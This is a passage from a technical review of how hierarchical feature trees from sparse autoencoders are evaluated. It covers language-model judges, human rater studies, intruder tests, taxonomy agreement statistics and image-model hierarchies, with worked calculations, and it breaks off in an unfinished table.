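A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose two judges each wrongly approve 20% of sibling pairs, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The chance that both approve the same wrong pair is

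e² + ρe(1 − e)

where e is 0.2. If their errors are independent, ρ is 0 and both are wrong on 4% of pairs, so requiring both to approve removes most of the mistakes. If ρ is 0.5, both are wrong on 12%. If ρ is 1, both are wrong on 20% and the second judge adds nothing. Two judges that agree on a link could be in any of these situations. Researchers can find out which only by including pairs for which they already know the right answer.

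A judge's scores are also unreliable if the reference labels are wrong. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini judged how well new labels agreed with Neuronpedia's. One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The trained explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts, but Neuronpedia's label was about technical terms for computing, so the judge gave the correct description a score of 0. When people checked 100 descriptions with a score of 0, they blamed a poor or wrong original label in about 44% of cases and the judge in 11%. About 28% were clear errors by the explainer, and most of the rest involved features too rarely active to describe well.

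The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, did reasonably well in a separate check. One person compared 100 pairs of descriptions, and the judge had the opposite preference in only 3, though the two matched exactly in just 64. A different judge would have received the same faulty label for the "rather than" feature and might well have made the same mistake, but checking the label against real activations would have caught it.

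### Controls for a tree

None of these experiments tests a parent-child link. Four controls would come closer, because each keeps most of the tree's features or its construction fixed and changes something that matters to a hierarchy:

| Control | What stays fixed | What a real hierarchy predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled parents | The features, and the number of children each parent has | Coverage and approval both fall sharply |
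| Sibling pairs | The general topic | The judge approves far fewer siblings than parents and children |
| Reversed direction | The two features | The judge picks the tree's parent as the broader one, whichever comes first in the prompt |
| Tree built on a random network | The text, the SAE design and the linking rule | The trained network's tree has clearly better links |

Shuffling should swap parents that are active about equally often, because a parent that is nearly always active covers almost any child by chance. The random network should come in two versions, with and without the trained embeddings, to show how much of the tree depends only on what the model learned about individual words.

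Asking about direction would help with the two invented trees discussed earlier, which had the same share of true links (40%) but very different approval rates. Suppose the judge also has to say which feature is broader. It is right on 95% of true links and picks at random on the rest. If t is the share of true links, the judge picks the tree's parent in this share of cases:

0.95t + 0.5(1 − t) = 0.5 + 0.45t

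With t at 0.4, the result is 68% for both trees, correctly showing that neither has more true links.

The judge might pick the tree's parent more than half the time even on bad links. Features from a smaller SAE tend to be broader, so "taxes and fees" may look broader than "tonight" even though the two are unrelated. Shuffling the parents would show how often this happens. If the judge picked the parent in 65% of shuffled pairs, a result of 68% for the real tree would be little evidence that its links are good.

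Luo and colleagues' comparison with a post-hoc tree doesn't replace any of these controls. Zhang's comparison of WordNet families with 500 randomized ones is closer to shuffling parents, although people, not an SAE, arranged the WordNet families.

Shuffled pairs would also give researchers a set of links that are nearly all wrong, which they could use to measure how often different judges make the same mistakes. Three of the four controls need little compute compared with training the SAEs, while the other requires training a second set of SAEs on a random network. The controls could provide good evidence that children are special cases of their parents, but not that people would choose the same branches.

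## Human raters on single features

Several research groups have asked people about SAE features one at a time, often to check whether a language model is a fair substitute for a human rater. How independent the answers are depends on the task. A rater who reads a model's description of a feature first may just repeat it.

| The rater's task | What the rater receives | How a language model could influence the answer |
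|---|---|---|
| Write a description | Texts that activate the feature | It can't |
| Repeat the automated test | Activating texts, then new texts without marks | It can't, but the study compares the answers with a model's |
| Rate a finished description | A model's description and the evidence for it | The description suggests what to look for |
| Find the intruder | Four activating texts and one other text | It can't |

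### Writing a description

In 2024, researchers who introduced new SAE designs used human raters to check that the features were still understandable. A rater looked at texts that activated a feature, usually without knowing which SAE it came from. The rater wrote an explanation if one came to mind, then judged whether the feature was interpretable ("yes", "maybe" or "no").

One study compared standard SAEs with the Gated SAE, which computes whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active. Raters judged 150 features from one language model and 192 from another. With "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, but the 90% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.26. In a later comparison of three designs, including the JumpReLU SAE, five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs. The three designs got similar ratings.

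Human ratings can detect larger differences. Crowdworkers who rated interpretability from 0 to 100 gave random SAE features an average of 52.8, compared with 32.6 for random neurons.

In the design comparisons, no language model suggested an explanation to the raters. But the raters didn't have to test their explanations on new texts, so in effect they judged their own explanations. A rater who noticed a pattern in the strongest examples could answer "yes" even if the pattern didn't hold anywhere else.

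### Repeating the automated test

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training penalty that discourages an SAE from spreading one concept over several similar features. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scores the labels. To check its scores, three people recruited at a university also made predictions.

Each person worked through 30 features from Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they read the same activating texts as the explainer, wrote a one-sentence description, and used it to predict which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. That gave 450 predictions per person, which Jin and colleagues compared with GPT-5-mini's:

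| Rater | Predictions that matched GPT-5-mini's | Predictions that differed | Correlation between feature scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 10 of 450 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 96.7% | 15 of 450 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 97.6% | 11 of 450 | 0.86 |

A match rate can be high just because most of the correct answers are "no". Jin and colleagues print only one of the scorer's tests, which is for a feature for words describing round shapes. On a simple reading, 5 of its 15 texts fit the label. If two raters each picked 5 of the 15 texts at random, they would match on (1/3)² + (2/3)², or 56%, of the texts on average. If each picked only one, they would match on 88%. The average match of 97.3% is well above both, so this kind of imbalance doesn't explain it.

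The correlations are lower because the scores have little room to vary. GPT-5-mini's scores averaged about 0.92 on the two kinds of SAE that the 30 features came from. For a typical feature, a rater therefore gets about 14 of the 15 texts right, and one different answer changes the score by 0.07.

Each answer is either "yes" or "no", so a rater who gives the same answer as GPT-5-mini is right or wrong along with it. If the 30 features were typical, GPT-5-mini made about 36 mistakes in 450 predictions. Each rater disagreed with it on only 10 to 15 texts, so each would have made at least 21 of the same mistakes.

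Most likely, the people and the model inferred the same pattern from the examples, and the feature did not quite follow it. This supports the view that a language model can stand in for people on this task, but it also means that agreement between them does not establish accuracy. On these figures, a rater and GPT-5-mini were both wrong more often than they disagreed.

The match doesn't show that the raters would have described the features in the same way. In the printed test, most of the texts that don't fit the label have nothing to do with shapes, such as one about a football team's search for a coach. Someone who had written "words for shapes" could therefore give almost the same answers as someone who had written "words for round shapes". The only tricky text mentions the eleventh "round" of a sports season. Replacing the scorer with a person doesn't make it easier to detect overly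 broad labels using unrelated texts.

People who write labels this way miss absorption just as the explainer does. The new penalty reduced absorption, but the average label score barely changed, from 0.921 to 0.924.

Jin and colleagues also repeated the scoring with GPT-5, a larger model from the same company. Its scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the SAE design, mostly higher than the correlations with people's scores. But GPT-5 replaced only the scorer, so the two models presumably worked from the same labels, whereas each person wrote their own. The higher correlations may therefore have little to do with how people and models think.

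### Rating a finished description

Checking a description is quicker than writing one. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked people to check finished descriptions of SAE features written by an AI agent. Each description covers what activates the feature, what the language model tends to write when researchers turn the feature up, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might respond to words about cats and make the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely". The agent can revise its description for up to 10 rounds, and a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grades the connection from 1 to 5.

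Two researchers with experience of SAEs separately rated the agent's accounts of 40 features on the same scale, without knowing the model's grades. With 4 or 5 counted as a pass, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdict matched one researcher's on 38 of the 40 features and the other's on 37. These matches include accounts that both the model and the researcher rejected. The two researchers agreed with each other on 37, so the model matched each of them about as well as they matched each other.

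The model's grades correlated with the researchers' ratings at 0.81 and 0.78. Liu and colleagues chose the 40 features to include low, middle and high grades, which makes high correlations easier to get. When a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, regraded the eligible accounts from a larger set of 250 features, its verdicts matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 80.4% of the time, and the correlation was 0.65. If models shared habits that people lack, we would expect DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grades to correlate more strongly with GPT-5.6-Sol's than with the researchers'. The correlation was weaker, but the two sets of features are too different for this to be strong evidence against shared habits.

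The researchers did not know the model's grades, but they did read the agent's accounts. This creates a risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters. For example, a language model described the random network's "Stark" feature as nouns for people or entities with authority. A rater who read this description first might think of Tony Stark as the head of a company and accept it, while a rater who had only the texts would probably notice the repeated letters.

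DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the same accounts as the researchers, so a persuasive account could have influenced all three in the same direction and produced agreement even if the account was wrong. The published agreement statistics imply that the less common verdict made up about three in ten of the researchers' ratings, so they did not simply approve everything. To measure anchoring, a study could mix in accounts written for other features and count how many the raters accept. It could also ask half the raters to write their own description before reading the agent's.

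There is another reason to be cautious about using this study to support labels. The researchers rated how well each account described the activating texts, which is what a tree node's label is supposed to do, but the results Liu and colleagues report are about the connection between those texts and the model's output.

They also asked the researchers to classify each connection:

- **Equivalent:** the feature responds to and promotes the same concept, such as construction materials and words like "mortar".
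- **Shift:** the two concepts differ but have a clear relation, such as tourism and the names of resorts.
- **Break:** the evidence shows no meaningful relation, as with a feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British words such as "whilst".

The researchers chose the same category for only 28 of the 40 features. They agreed least when deciding how two concepts are related, a task closer to judging a parent-child link than rating a single description is.

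This disagreement also makes one of the paper's main findings less certain. Liu and colleagues classified 215 features, with help from a language model, and found that 70.7% were not equivalent. The exact figure depends on how strictly a rater defines equivalence, but the examples still show that a label for what activates a feature may not describe its effects. This matters for steering a model with a labeled tree, because turning down a feature labeled "tourism" might mainly make the model less likely to mention particular resorts.

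### Finding the intruder

Raters can also show that they recognise a pattern without using a description. In an intruder test, they see several items that belong together and one that doesn't, and pick the odd one out. Paulo and Belrose adapted this test to SAE features in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, using SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2, a very small language model.

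Each question has five short texts. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates some other feature. Marks show the active tokens in the four real examples. The intruder has marks on random tokens, so that a lack of marks doesn't reveal it. Random guessing would identify the intruder 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose acted as the human raters. Their accuracy averaged 65% on 56 features, rising to 78% when the examples came from the feature's strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, while about one in seven scored below 30%. The difference between strong and weaker activations matters for trees because activation coverage counts weak activations as much as strong ones.

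Five language models took the same test. The table shows how closely each pair of raters agreed on which features were easy and which were hard:

| | Human | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | QwQ 32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.58 | | | |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.63 | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 | |
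| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Llama 3.1 8B barely beat guessing, with an accuracy of 27%. The four stronger models correlate with each other at 0.85 to 0.91 and with people at 0.77 to 0.84. This could mean that the models share ways of grouping texts that people don't. But the human scores come from only 10 to 20 questions per feature, while the table gives 100 for the models (another passage says 50 for Claude). A score based on fewer questions contains more luck, and luck lowers correlations:

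expected correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × model reliability)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between features. Suppose that the true accuracies of the features have a standard deviation of 0.25. Human scores based on 15 questions would then have a reliability of about 0.85, and model scores based on 100 questions would have a reliability of about 0.97. The four stronger models correlate with each other at 0.875 on average, which becomes 0.90 after correcting for luck. If people agreed with the models just as closely, we would expect a correlation of

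0.90 × √(0.85 × 0.97) ≈ 0.82

The actual average for the four models is 0.805, so noise could account for most of the gap. The rest is too small to measure with 56 features, which give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.68 to 0.88 around a correlation of 0.80.

One result doesn't fit this calculation. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people answered only 3 to 5 questions about each, yet their scores correlated at 0.87. Under the same assumptions, the scores of two people who thought exactly alike would correlate at only about 0.60 if they answered different questions. The two may have answered the same questions, in which case luck would have affected both scores in the same way, but the paper doesn't specify this. Or the calculation may overstate the noise, which would leave more of the gap to explain. Claude's scores correlated with one person's at 0.86 and with the other's at 0.69,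 so the choice of person may matter as much as the choice between a person and a model. Giving people and models identical questions and comparing their answers one by one would help settle this.

The direction of the differences is more reassuring, because people mostly did better than Claude. Paulo and Belrose take this as a sign that models are not finding convoluted patterns that people can't. If many features had patterns that only models could see, we would expect Claude to have done better. But the people had some advantages. They knew the experiment well and, unlike the models, could remember earlier questions about a feature. Paulo and Belrose shuffled the order of the features to reduce the effect of memory.

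Human intruder scores also provide a check on the label-based tests. They correlated at 0.84 with Claude's intruder scores, 0.69 with fuzzing scores and only 0.50 with detection scores. Some of this difference arises because the human and Claude intruder scores come from the same task. But a good detection score, the kind SAEBench reports, seems to be a fairly weak predictor of whether people will recognise a feature's pattern.

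### What single-feature ratings can support

These studies reasonably support the claim that a node can be described in words, at least for many features. The raters in *C2R* wrote descriptions and used them to make mostly accurate predictions. The intruder test supports the slightly different claim that people can recognise a pattern, whether or not they can put it into words. It also shows that a sizeable minority of features mean little to people.

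The studies also suggest that a strong language model is a decent substitute for a person on questions about a single feature. The evidence is thin, though, because the three recent studies cover only 126 features in total, and all the raters except the three university recruits were interpretability researchers. None of the features came from an SAE trained as a tree. The results may well carry over, since the 2024 comparisons found little difference between designs, but that isn't safe to assume for a particular tree.

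Like scoring against random texts, the intruder test can miss an interpretation that is too broad. A rater who thinks the "today and tonight" feature responds to any word about time will still spot an intruder about taxes, but if the intruder were about mornings, the rater would have to guess. The published test doesn't select intruders for their similarity to the real examples, so it rarely requires raters to distinguish a child from its parent or siblings.

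Harder intruders would fix that problem, but neither ratings of isolated features nor label scores depend on how the features are arranged. There are 8⁷, or about 2.1 million, ways to arrange the eight features of the "time" tree with one of them at the top, and all of them would get the same ratings. Raters have to consider at least two features at once to tell a good arrangement from a bad one.

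## Human raters on hierarchies

None of the papers on SAE feature trees described so far reports having independent raters judge the parent-child links. Muchane and colleagues came closest when they read examples of linked features, but they had built the tree themselves and knew which features it linked. The nearest evidence comes from SAE categories that don't form a tree, older research on topic hierarchies, and studies that compare people with language models as judges of taxonomies.

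### Labelling categories without seeing the model's labels

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used SAEs to sort the sentences that language models write while working through a problem. They averaged the activations over each sentence and gave each SAE only 5 to 50 features, so each feature works as a category of sentence. For each category, the explainer, OpenAI's o4-mini, read the 100 sentences with the strongest activations and 100 random ones, then wrote a title and a description.

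To check these labels, one person used the sentences to write titles and descriptions for one model's 15 categories, without seeing o4-mini's. Venhoff and colleagues count eight exact matches, six partial matches and one disagreement.

In the mismatches, the person tended to name the subject matter, while o4-mini named the sentences' function in the reasoning. For example, the person wrote "Calculate physical properties" where o4-mini wrote "Applying Known Formulas". In the one disagreement, the person wrote "Logical & Combinatorial Statements" and o4-mini wrote "Stating Intermediate Results".

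The prompt probably explains part of this disagreement. It included instructions to identify the "precise cognitive function" of the sentences and to make the title as simple and abstract as possible. Someone without those instructions would have less reason to prefer function to subject. Venhoff and colleagues side with o4-mini because its label better reflects the reasoning function they want to study. That suits their purpose, but a test of whether the categories are human-like would need to check o4-mini's label against the person's.

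A label that is somewhat too broad can reasonably count as a partial match in a flat list. But a feature's position in a tree depends on how broad it is, so labelling the "today and tonight" feature "words about time" would put it at the wrong level.

A preference for function over subject can change the whole arrangement. For example, four features might respond to definitions in physics, conclusions in physics, definitions in law and conclusions in law. Someone grouping by subject would put them under "physics" and "law", while someone grouping by function would put them under "definitions" and "conclusions". Both trees have the same four features with the same labels, and every child is a special case of its parent, but no two features share a parent in both trees. A person and a model could therefore agree on 14 labels out of 15 and still disagree completely about how to arrange the features.

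Venhoff and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1-mini, the judge that grades their categories, with human raters. One of the judge's tasks is to rate how similar two categories are, based on their titles and descriptions, which is the closest this study comes to judging a link in a hierarchy. Across the grading tasks, agreement between the judge and people was 0.45 to 0.52, on scales where 1 is perfect, and it was much higher for well-defined categories. The team first tried to measure similarity by comparing the features' directions in the SAE, but switched to the judge because the directions were almost identical in every SAE they tried.

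### Intruder tests for topic hierarchies

Topic models find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, and some of them arrange these groups in a tree. Researchers in this field have long used human raters. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Scalable and Robust Construction of Topical Hierarchies*, tested their trees with two intruder tasks from earlier work, which had adapted an idea that Chang and colleagues published in 2009:

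- **Phrase task:** the rater sees four phrases. Three are typical of one topic and the fourth comes from a sibling topic. For instance, "web search" might appear among "database system", "query processing" and "concurrency control".
- **Topic task:** the rater sees a parent topic and four candidate children, each represented by its five top phrases. Three are real children and the fourth is not.

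In both tasks, the rater picks the intruder or says that they can't choose. The phrase task is harder than Paulo and Belrose's intruder test on single SAE features because its intruder always comes from a sibling.

Wang and colleagues compared four ways of building trees from news articles and the titles of research papers. Three people with a background in computer science answered 200 phrase questions and 160 topic questions about the trees, and a method scored higher when they answered its questions both correctly and consistently. Wang and colleagues' own method and another called splitLDA did about equally well on phrases, which the researchers had expected because the two methods find the topics within a single level in the same way. Their method did better than splitLDA on the topic questions.

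People found the nodes of the two trees about equally coherent but recognised the links better in one of them. This supports the argument that ratings of single features can't establish that a tree is well arranged. The evidence is modest, though. If the 160 topic questions were spread evenly over four methods and two collections of text, each tree had only 20, so the standard error is about 11 percentage points for an accuracy near 50%.

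When the topic task is applied to feature trees, a rater may be able to find the intruder without looking at the parent. If three candidates are about "today", "day" and "morning" and the fourth is about taxes, the answer is obvious whatever the parent is. A correct answer then shows that the three siblings belong together, but not that they belong under this parent. The task also can't detect links where the child is broader than the parent, because raters don't have to say which topic is broader.

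### Model judges compared with people

Many recent papers on automatic taxonomies use a language model as the judge, and some check its judgments against those of human raters. These taxonomies organise documents rather than SAE features, but the judge's task is often similar to the one Luo and colleagues gave Qwen3-Max.

In *Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews*, Fereidouni, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) built a tree of complaints from about 600,000 reviews. GPT-4o judged whether each child was a more specific subtopic of its parent and whether the siblings in each set were similarly specific. Two people repeated each task on 100 items. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE [software engineering] Domain?*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) had two people and five language models grade complete taxonomies of software problems on 12 criteria.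 In *TAXOALIGN*, Lahiri, Hou and Sanyal (2025) had GPT-4.1 and three people grade how closely generated outlines of research fields resembled outlines from published surveys.

| Study | What the raters judged | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fereidouni and colleagues | Single parent-child links | 0.351 | 0.459 and 0.461 |
| Fereidouni and colleagues | Sets of siblings | 0.250 | 0.465 with one of the two people |
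| Nakashima and colleagues | Whole taxonomies of coding errors | 0.588 | 0.519 to 0.711 for three models, −0.149 to 0.189 for two |
| Lahiri and colleagues | Similarity to a human-made outline | 0.61 and 0.73 | 0.527 |

The studies use different statistics, so their numbers aren't comparable across rows. *TAXOALIGN* uses one statistic for agreement between people and another for the model, so its two figures aren't directly comparable either.

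In the software study, agreement with people depended heavily on which model was the judge. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with the two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, also the newest models in their families, agreed with them less, and Llama's agreement was below zero. Nakashima and colleagues dropped those two and tested the other three on seven more sets of taxonomies, with similar success. But they combined all 12 criteria into one agreement figure. Only one criterion covers whether children belong to their parents, so a judge could match people on clear wording and do worse on parent-child links.

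*TAXOALIGN* reports a moderate correlation between human and GPT-4.1 scores, but a one-point difference in people's ratings of structure almost disappears in GPT-4.1's scores. People gave outlines made with the paper's own method an average of 3.17 out of 5 for structure, compared with 2.17 for a rival called AutoSurvey. On the full test set, GPT-4.1 gave the paper's method 2.42 or 2.50, depending on the version, and AutoSurvey 2.43. The comparison is imperfect because people rated a sample of only 20 topics and GPT-4.1 gave a single mark for structure and content together.

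Automated measures can also give conflicting results. In *EvoTaxo*, Li, Ma and Ye (2026) built taxonomies of Reddit posts. They scored each link with a model trained to decide whether one statement follows from another, and used a language model to judge whether each path from root to leaf becomes steadily more specific. On posts about US immigration raids, one of the five methods they compared came second on the judge's score and last on the link score. The two measures differ, but a path that contains bad links should score poorly too. We can't determine which measure is closer to human judgment by adding more automated scores.

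### When people agree more with the model than with each other

In the app-review study, GPT-4o agreed with each annotator more closely than the annotators agreed with each other. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o falls within the range of human disagreement and that its judgments about links are reliable. Their figures are detailed enough to check this.

The statistic they use, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

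κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators gave the same answer on 66 of the 100 links. Their kappa of 0.351 implies chance agreement of about 48%. Because this is below 50%, one annotator must have approved more than half of the links and the other fewer than half. The only split that also fits GPT-4o's figures is 61 links approved by one annotator and 39 by the other. The stricter annotator therefore rejected 28 links that the other approved, and approved 6 that the other rejected.

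If the disagreements came from random mistakes, we would expect them to be more evenly balanced. It seems more likely that the annotators had different standards, even though they followed the same written guide. One may have accepted any sensible subtopic while the other wanted a strict special case. Those two standards would also give different answers for a racket under tennis or divorce under marriage.

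On each of the 34 disputed links, GPT-4o had to side with one annotator or the other. It therefore matched somebody on all 34, whereas the annotators, by definition, matched each other on none. This gives any judge an advantage. If h is the share of links on which the people agree, and m is the share of those links on which the judge gives the same answer as both of them, then the judge's average agreement with one person is

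hm + (1 − h)/2

With h at 0.66 and m at 0.848, this is 73%, which is the average of the published figures (74% and 72%). The judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other whenever

m ≥ 1.5 − 1/(2h)

If the two people agreed on 66% of the links (h = 0.66), the judge needs to match them on only about 74% of those (m = 0.74) to appear as good as a human rater. It could therefore contradict both people on about a quarter of the links they agreed about. If they agreed on 90% of the links, the judge would need to match them on about 94% of those. The comparison is therefore easier to pass when the human ratings are less consistent.

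GPT-4o did better than the minimum, matching both annotators on 56 of the 66 links they agreed about. This is reasonably good evidence that it can judge links of this kind. The other 10 matter most here, because on them GPT-4o contradicted two people who otherwise had quite different standards. If links like these share a pattern, they could reveal a grouping that models accept and people don't, or the reverse. Fereidouni and colleagues don't report what these links were or whether GPT-4o was too lenient on them.

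The results for siblings are weaker. After the researchers reduced the ratings to "adequate" and "inadequate", the annotators agreed on only 53 of the 100 sets. GPT-4o matched the first annotator on 81 sets, including 42 of those 53. It must have matched the first annotator on 39 of the 47 disputed sets and the second on the other 8, so it matched the second on only 50 of the 100 sets, a figure the paper doesn't give. GPT-4o's ratings seem to fit the first annotator's idea of a consistent set of siblings, which the second annotator didn't share. Judging siblings also resembles judging a tree's overall arrangement more than judging a single link does.

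The human raters and GPT-4o may both have been responding to well-matched names. The tree contains 20 top-level categories from an earlier taxonomy written by experts, but the language model Qwen3-235B named the new nodes. For the most specific nodes, it was given the names of the ancestors and of any siblings it had already named, and was told to make each new name clearly a subcategory of the parent. Anyone who judges links from these names is partly judging how well Qwen3-235B followed its instructions. This applies to human raters too, so a study of feature trees should give raters the texts that activate the features and leave out the labels.

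### A study that would test a feature tree

Researchers could adapt the topic task to SAE features fairly easily. Each question would show a parent feature and four candidate children, three real and one intruder. Five short texts with the active tokens marked would represent each feature. Raters who had not seen the tree would have to pick one candidate as the intruder, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and they could report their confidence separately. The parent's texts should not repeat those of the candidates, or raters could match sentences instead of meanings.

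In the "time" tree, the parent "daily timescale" has three children, one for "today" and "tonight", one for "day", and one for parts of a day. An intruder about taxes would test only whether the branch has a common topic. A better intruder is the feature for units such as "week", from the neighbouring branch. Someone who groups "day" with "week" might pick "today and tonight" as the odd one out. If raters made this mistake consistently, it would show where their grouping differs from the tree's.

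The same task needs two comparisons. One uses a shuffled tree, in which the "children" come from unrelated parents. Raters should do no better than guessing on it, so a higher score would mean that something other than meaning gives the intruder away, such as the length of its texts. In the other comparison, different raters answer the original questions with the parent hidden. This measures how much they can work out from the siblings alone. Some possible results are:

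| Parent shown | Parent hidden | Shuffled tree | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 25% | People recognise the children as belonging to this parent |
| 70% | 70% | 25% | The siblings belong together, but the parent adds nothing |
| 32% | 30% | 25% | People recognise few of the branches |
| 70% | 50% | 45% | The questions contain an unintended clue |

With 200 independent questions, the standard error of a score at the level of guessing is

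√(0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 percentage points. A score above 31% would therefore be hard to explain by luck. Comparing two conditions takes more data. If the true scores were 60% with the parent shown and 50% with it hidden, the difference would have a standard error of about 5 points with 200 questions in each condition. The study would detect it only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 400 questions per condition.

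The questions also need to be independent. If 20 people each answered the same 10 questions, the study would have 200 answers but only 10 branches. Suppose that answers to the same question correlate at 0.2. The 200 answers would then contain about as much information as

200 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 42

independent ones, and the standard error would rise to nearly 7 points. It is better to use 200 different parents and have three people answer each question. That still allows researchers to measure how well people agree. If an answer takes 90 seconds, 200 questions with three raters in each of the three conditions would take 45 hours of raters' time in total, which is cheap compared with training a set of SAEs.

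A separate task should test direction. Raters would see two features in random order and say whether the first is broader, the second is broader, or neither is. The pairs should include real links, siblings and shuffled pairs, for the same reasons as in the tests of a link judge. The instructions must say whether parts and aspects count as narrower, or raters may apply different standards, as the annotators of the app reviews did. Alternatively, raters could say whether the narrower feature is a kind, a part or an aspect of the broader one. But they might not agree well, since the two researchers in Liu and colleagues' study often disagreed about how two concepts were related.

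Researchers should give the same questions to a language model such as Qwen3-Max and report how often it matches the human raters on questions where the raters agree with each other. They could also count how many of the branches that people consistently reject the model approves. That count would begin to provide real data in place of the 75% pass rate invented for trees that are orderly only to models.

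Even a high score on the intruder task would show only that people can recognise a branch when it is shown to them. Two quite different trees could both score well, as they could on the tests of single links. To find out which groups people would choose themselves, researchers have to start from categories people made without seeing either tree.

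## Comparing feature trees with categories that people produced

Biologists, lexicographers and psychologists recorded many such categories before anyone trained an SAE, so no explainer or link judge can have influenced them. They are good candidates for an independent criterion, but SAE researchers have made little use of them. Even a study of whether SAE hierarchies are meaningful used a human-made taxonomy only to check its metrics, not its hierarchies.

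### Image hierarchies without a language-model judge

In that study, published in June 2026, Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of SAE, each with about 6,100 features, on three networks that process images. CLIP learned from captioned images, DINOv2 learned from images alone, and Gemma 4 E2B is a small Google model that handles both text and images.

One of the SAEs, the H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues, has built-in links. For the others, Grandien and colleagues calculated

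link strength = (child's total activation on images where the parent is also active) ÷ (child's total activation on all images)

and linked two features if the result reached 0.9. This is activation coverage, except that images count for more if they activate the child strongly. They then removed features with more than about 300 children, which are often active on almost everything, and very small groups. A feature can have several parents, so the results are not strictly trees.

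The hierarchies for CLIP varied a lot in size (averages over three training runs):

| SAE design | Features in the hierarchy | Links | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| Separate sparsity penalties for groups of features | 974 | 2,641 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
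| H-SAE (built-in links) | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No language model approves any of these links. Labels appear only in the illustrations, and an automated naming method supplied at least some of them. It named one feature "asheville", an American city, although the feature responds mainly to birds flying against an open sky. This mistake did not affect the scores.

Grandien and colleagues computed the scores by comparing images. For each feature, they measured how similar the images that activate it are to one another. A link passes their abstractness test if the child's images are more alike than the parent's. They also measured how similar siblings are, and whether parents and children are active together at consistent strengths.

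The standard SAE did well on abstractness and sibling similarity, but its active parents rarely had an active child, and the strengths of parents and children were largely inconsistent. The Matryoshka design with nested sparsity levels did better on both of these measures and was the only one to produce many features below the second level. But about 1,700 of its 3,341 features are near-duplicates of a sibling, meaning that the two are active together on more than half of the images that activate either. Most of these are at the lower levels, so some of the extra depth may be repetition. Almost no links in the H-SAE passed the abstractness test, though about half would pass by chance.

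Grandien and colleagues conclude that SAEs can find features that form meaningful but mostly shallow hierarchies, and that absorption remains a central problem.

"Meaningful" here depends on how a network represents similarity. The published baselines suggest that the metrics for each SAE use the same image network that the SAE was trained on. Two random features have a similarity of about 0.6 for CLIP but only about 0.03 for DINOv2, which fits the networks' different similarity scales. If so, CLIP's grouping of swimming pools with billiards would raise the sibling similarity of the "pool" node. The evaluation would then still be circular without a language-model judge, because the network under study would also be used to measure similarity.

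People did help check one part of this yardstick, the measure of how alike a feature's images are. The measure comes from Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They showed 71 people pairs of image sets and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. The measure agreed with the majority in 79% of cases, but in only 56% when the two sets' scores were less than 0.1 apart. The abstractness test counts any difference between parent and child, including those below 0.1.

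Grandien and colleagues checked their metrics on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using a hierarchy based on WordNet. They treated each class as a feature that is active on the photographs in that class. About 94% of the links in the hierarchy passed the abstractness test, which they take as support for the metric.

But almost any nested grouping would pass this check. Suppose a category contained only poodles and fire engines. If two images of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8 and two of different kinds have 0.3, the average for the combined category is about 0.55. Poodles and fire engines each average 0.8, so both links to the combined category pass. The check shows that the metric can be used to identify the broader of two nested categories, but not whether people would form that category. The siblings in ImageNet have an average similarity of 0.86, but Grandien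 and colleagues give no figure for shuffled siblings. They also do not compare an SAE's hierarchy with ImageNet's.

### Placing features in the classification of species

Pach and colleagues compared SAE features with a human-made taxonomy. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs sorted by species. Its nested dictionaries had 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features. They took these sizes from the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the dataset.

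To place a feature in the taxonomy, they took the 16 photographs that activated it most strongly. For each of the 120 pairs, they found the lowest common ancestor, which is the smallest group that contains both species. Its depth is 1 for a kingdom, 2 for a phylum, 3 for a class, 4 for an order, 5 for a family, 6 for a genus and 7 for a species. If two species share no kingdom, the depth is 0. The feature's score is the average depth over all pairs.

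With four photographs there are only six pairs, so we can work out two invented cases by hand:

| Photographs | Depths of the six pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|
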